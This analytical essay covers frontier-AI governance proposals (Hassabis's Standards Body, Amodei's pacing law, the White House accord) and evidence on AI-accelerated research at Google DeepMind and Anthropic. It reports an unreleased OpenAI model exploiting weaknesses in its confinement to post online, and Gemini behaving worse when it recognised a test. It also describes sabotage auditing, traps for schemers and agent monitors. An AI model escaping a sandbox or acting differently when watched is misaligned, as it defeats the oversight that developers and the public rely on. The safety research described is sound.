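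In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US Standards Body for the most capable models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would provide most of the Standards Body's funding, enough for it to hire first-rate experts and test models on a large scale. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold most of the board seats and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

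The Standards Body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that passed the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it was developed and whether or not it was freely downloadable. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. At first, developers of frontier models would volunteer them for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and for signs of deception and attempts to get round safety restrictions. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter. In time they would write secret tests of their own, so that labs could not train their models to pass.

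Once this process had proved "effective and robust", it could quickly become compulsory, and no one could deploy a frontier model in the US unless it passed. Hassabis does not say when this would happen or who would judge that the process was ready.

Hassabis mentions a slowdown in only one clause, saying that if the situation became serious enough, the Standards Body could do more, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". This improves on the Davos answer because it gives a particular institution the job of organizing a joint slowdown. But he does not say what evidence would justify one, how long it might last or what would happen to a lab that refused.

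| Proposal | Who must act | What triggers a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| CERN model | Leading researchers worldwide, and the companies and governments behind them | AGI getting close, though Hassabis names nobody to decide when |
| Conditional pause | All leading developers and, in Hassabis's answer, the whole world | Everyone else's agreement |
| Standards Body | The US government to set it up, and the labs to fund it and submit models | A judgement that the danger is serious enough, by someone Hassabis does not name |

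Hassabis also lists good practices that the Standards Body would encourage, such as publishing technical details of models, vetting key staff and giving safety and security research "sufficient resourcing". That phrase is the closest he comes to addressing how much labour and computing power should go to safety, a question the April 2025 paper left open, but he gives no figure. The Standards Body could make the phrase more concrete by asking each lab what share of its computing power goes to safety research and publishing the answers.

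### Doubts about the Standards Body

Rivals welcomed the essay. Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, and the head of Microsoft endorsed it. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred its proposal to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Such wide support makes the proposal more likely to be adopted, but it may also mean that the companies don't expect the proposal to restrict them much.

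Kahn describes problems at FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. One of its former heads of enforcement said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to put warning labels on high-risk firms but labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved one. An AI regulator would be even more tempted to favour the firms it regulates, since only a few labs would provide most of its money and much of the expertise it needed. Independent board members would help, but only if the labs could not cut the budget after an unwelcome decision.

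Amodei wants a government agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block dangerous models from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Hassabis argues for starting with voluntary tests because the science is unsettled. He said at Stanford that leading scientists would not agree even on a short list of checks, and that a rule written two years earlier would almost certainly be wrong by now. This is a good reason to keep changing the tests, but a weak one for letting labs skip them. A voluntary scheme is least likely to catch a lab that is behind and in a hurry, and in the race model much of the danger comes from such labs. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical argument for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory, with independent audits.

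A federal agency could be slow or swayed by current politics, and the improvised orders of June 2026 reflected poorly on direct government control. Both designs also favour companies that can afford lawyers and security teams. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models protects small developers only until their models are good enough to compete.

Both designs would be hard to extend to the rest of the world. Foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to pass the tests, and other countries might adopt the same standards, as many do with American drug approvals. But a government building a powerful model for its own armed forces would not need the American market. Altman has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies, and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. The forum might do more to persuade other governments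 to join, but it would give them little reason to reveal a military project.

The larger gap is that the test would be compulsory only for deployment, so a lab could use a model privately without it. The April 2025 paper predicts that AI systems will take over more and more research, and a lab could put a new model to work on building the next one months before offering either to the public. Kahn describes an unreleased model that OpenAI had confined to an environment without access to the wider internet. Given conflicting instructions about where to post a result, the model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in that environment, then posted the result online. OpenAI suspended its use and built new safeguards without waiting for its rivals to do the same. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the escape.

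## New leadership, a call to slow down and a measurement of AI's effect on research, August to December 2026

On 5 August 2026, three weeks after publishing his essay on the Standards Body, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He is a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

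The company said the change formalised a shift Hassabis had already begun, from management to AGI strategy and the scientific uses of AI. He told staff that AGI was close, that the next steps were critical for humanity, and that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Nolan also describes a bad few months for Gemini, whose next flagship model was well behind its June target. The lab had lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Both explanations could be true, since Hassabis may be tired of managing products and his employer may want someone who will ship them on time. Nolan reports no dispute over how fast AI should develop.

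Kavukcuoglu and, above him, Pichai are now mainly responsible for deciding how the lab uses its researchers and computing power. Hassabis can still influence those decisions, but his remarks about pausing were never commitments by the lab, and someone else would now have to carry out a pause. Legg's AGI Safety Council could recommend measures, which is less power than control of a budget. Nolan's account of the restructuring mentions neither Legg nor the council.

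Alphabet is also a founding investor in Discovery Loop, an outside venture that aims to automate research in machine learning and other sciences, and will supply it with computing power. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start it. Dean said that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Slowing Gemini down for safety would be such a decision, and Kavukcuoglu does not have that freedom.

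### The September call and the White House accord

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP's policy report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence also signed the request. In the text that Clark reproduced, the signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They were asking only for the option of a coordinated slowdown, but governments would have to build that option well before anyone needed it.

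Amodei went further in September and called on the industry to slow down. His first concern, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Hassabis endorsed the direction of the call, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk backed it too. But Google then launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so Hassabis's endorsement made no visible difference to the lab's releases. The launches were consistent with the condition he had set at Davos, that everyone take part.

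In November Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require frontier labs to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the labs, and it would allow the government to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a lab produces a new generation every six months and makes no other progress during the wait, each generation would take eight or nine months. The waiting period addresses the largest gap in the July proposal, the private use of untested models.

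The law would need the support of an administration that has favored voluntary measures. Sacks, who had preferred Hassabis's proposal to direct regulation, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

The administration has accepted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. On 3 December the White House said that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*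 (2026).

Hassabis had hoped to have his Standards Body running by the end of 2026, but these steps do not create it. Each company hires its own auditor instead of facing a single tester, so the auditor has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Google DeepMind had a safety team long before the accord, so that part requires little of it.

The accord may still be better than the July proposal in one respect, because internal controls apply to a lab's daily work, including its private use of models for research. An auditor could check, months before a release, whether AI agents have too much access to a lab's systems. Whether auditors will do this depends on standards the White House has not yet published.

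### What Google measured in October

A slowdown aimed at automated research needs a way to measure how much AI is speeding that research up. In October, Google published its own assessment in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied the first of the Gemini 4 models. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. The study appears in the report's chapter on loss of control, alongside Google's assessment of whether the model is aligned.

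AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

AI could write most of a lab's code without speeding up its research much. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time on a project, and the rest is spent choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI cuts the coding time by three-quarters, the project goes only about 1.3 times as fast, and the gain is smaller if researchers spend some of the saved time correcting the AI.

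Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google also looked at its internal index of model capability, which had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. The explanation is plausible, since Alphabet planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure for the year, according to The News International.

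Google DeepMind's safety team helped develop one of these capability indexes, which are fairly new. Shah and Farquhar write that the team worked with the research group Epoch AI on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mainly because it wanted an indicator of accelerating progress. The method estimates how capable each model is and how hard each test is, and puts both on one scale. Researchers can then compare models evaluated on different tests and follow progress after older tests become too easy. The units have no natural meaning, so if the index rises twice as fast, that does not mean researchers are twice as productive.

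An index can also be slow to reveal a change. Suppose a lab's models normally gain 10 points a year and typically land about 3 points above or below the trend. If the true rate doubles, a model released two months later will be less than 2 points above the old trend, which nobody would notice. After six months the gap is 5 points, which could still be one unusually good model. Argon's high score is consistent with both the start of an acceleration and a one-off increase in computing power. Google has much better information than outsiders for distinguishing the two, but a single model is weak evidence either way.

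### A different account in November

On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview in which Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent leap in capability and its faster launches. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), he meant that AI systems help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and debug successor models. He did not claim that the process runs on its own, and he said Google would keep human oversight. But Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. Software therefore has some control over a resource that safety and capability researchers both need.

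Earlier that month, METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, had estimated the effect of AI on research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

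The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the central figures, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI makes it about two-thirds faster than that.

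Even so, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" that it might soon do so.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a real concern in a race, but withholding the evidence also makes it hard for anyone to agree on when AI development is moving too fast.

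### How far the accounts fit together

AI can be a major factor in progress even if progress does not accelerate. Suppose ideas have become harder to find, and without AI the lab's progress would have slowed to 80% of its old rate. If AI brings it back to 100%, the index keeps rising in a straight line, although AI accounts for a fifth of the gain. Google's finding of no acceleration and Kavukcuoglu's statement could then both be correct. The pace of releases also differs from the pace of progress, because a lab can turn one advance into several models. The four Gemini 4 models had different trade-offs between speed and depth.

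Timing explains a little more of the difference. Google's figures on code run to September, and Kavukcuoglu spoke two months later, at the end of November. That is a short time for AI to go from having no significant effect on overall speed to playing a major role in the lab's gains, but the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement had more than doubled in the previous five months.

These explanations work less well for Argon. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and investment, yet Argon was the first model in the streak that Kavukcuoglu credited to self-improvement. Perhaps self-improvement mattered more for the later three, or perhaps he was using the term loosely. The two statements also had different audiences. Google was writing in a safety report, where high automation can bring heavier obligations, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in a newspaper interview,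 which is a chance to impress investors and recruits.

METR's result for Anthropic and Google's result for Google could both be right, since Anthropic may have got more out of AI researchers. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its models might have been less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

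The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with only Anthropic's public models, one could argue that progress jumped once without a lasting change in pace. Including recent unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An index with few such models would show an acceleration later, which is a problem if regulators see only what labs have released.

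A lab's description of its results can also leave out important details. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

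The number 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A lab crosses it when it observes or expects capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra says she thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

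"No significant acceleration" is similarly vague. A lab moving 1.2 times as fast might reasonably call that insignificant, but the effect could grow quickly if each generation of AI did more of the research on the next. The Argon report has sections on independent testing for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and manipulation, but none for automated research. An assessment of Google DeepMind by outsiders with the access METR had at Anthropic would be more useful than another interview. The assessors could start by checking how much of Argon's extra score comes from the added computing power.

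IFP concludes that the evidence supports rapid progress towards automated AI research but that the resulting acceleration is less well understood. This complicates Hassabis's July proposal to slow down when the danger becomes serious enough, because the systems may change before the labs agree on what they are measuring.

### The safety team prepares for near-future Gemini

Google DeepMind's safety team had already begun to plan for AI-driven research. It had previously focused on methods that might work for superintelligent systems and avoided Gemini's day-to-day problems, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team had changed its approach and was now "fully in the midgame".

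They think progress on aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over to the AI systems that will greatly speed up research, because the two are probably similar enough. Decisions made now may also be hard to undo later. And they want to be ready in case near-future Gemini models directly drive recursive AI research, since those models would then have to be aligned. This follows from the bootstrapping idea in the April 2025 plan, because a team that expects the first model in the chain to be a Gemini model has good reason to work on Gemini.

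A group called Deep Alignment now looks for methods likely to generalise to later systems and works with the Gemini teams to put them into production. It has studied, for example, how different stages of training affect a model's safety and whether training on synthetic documents can give it good principles.

The team has automated some of its own work. Gram, which builds on the auditing tool Petri, tests whether a model is inclined to sabotage its users or developers. It uses more realistic situations than Petri and automatically investigates the cause when a model misbehaves. Bad behaviour can have an innocent explanation. In one case, what looked like a model trying to preserve itself turned out to be a response to ambiguous instructions.

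Other AI agents compare two versions of a model and show researchers how a new training method has changed its behaviour. Several Deep Alignment projects have already used them. These tools speed up human researchers, who still choose the questions and judge the answers. The tools therefore belong to the early part of the plan, before people delegate whole research projects to AI.

Shah and Farquhar describe automated auditing as very tractable but are unsure that it matters for existential safety. They think tests that a deceptive model could not fool would matter a great deal but look close to impossible to build. Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it took the test to be about strategic ability. The team therefore also sets traps based on real situations from Gemini's use. It expects these to catch clumsy schemers but probably miss very competent ones. The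 team has also worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into the AI agents that the company uses internally.

The new strategy gives the safety team more influence over the models that people use, and ties it more closely to Gemini's schedule. If launches keep getting faster, it will have less time to study each model, unless the team's tools and staff grow at the same rate.

Shah and Farquhar do not say what share of Google DeepMind's staff, computing power or automated labour goes to safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.
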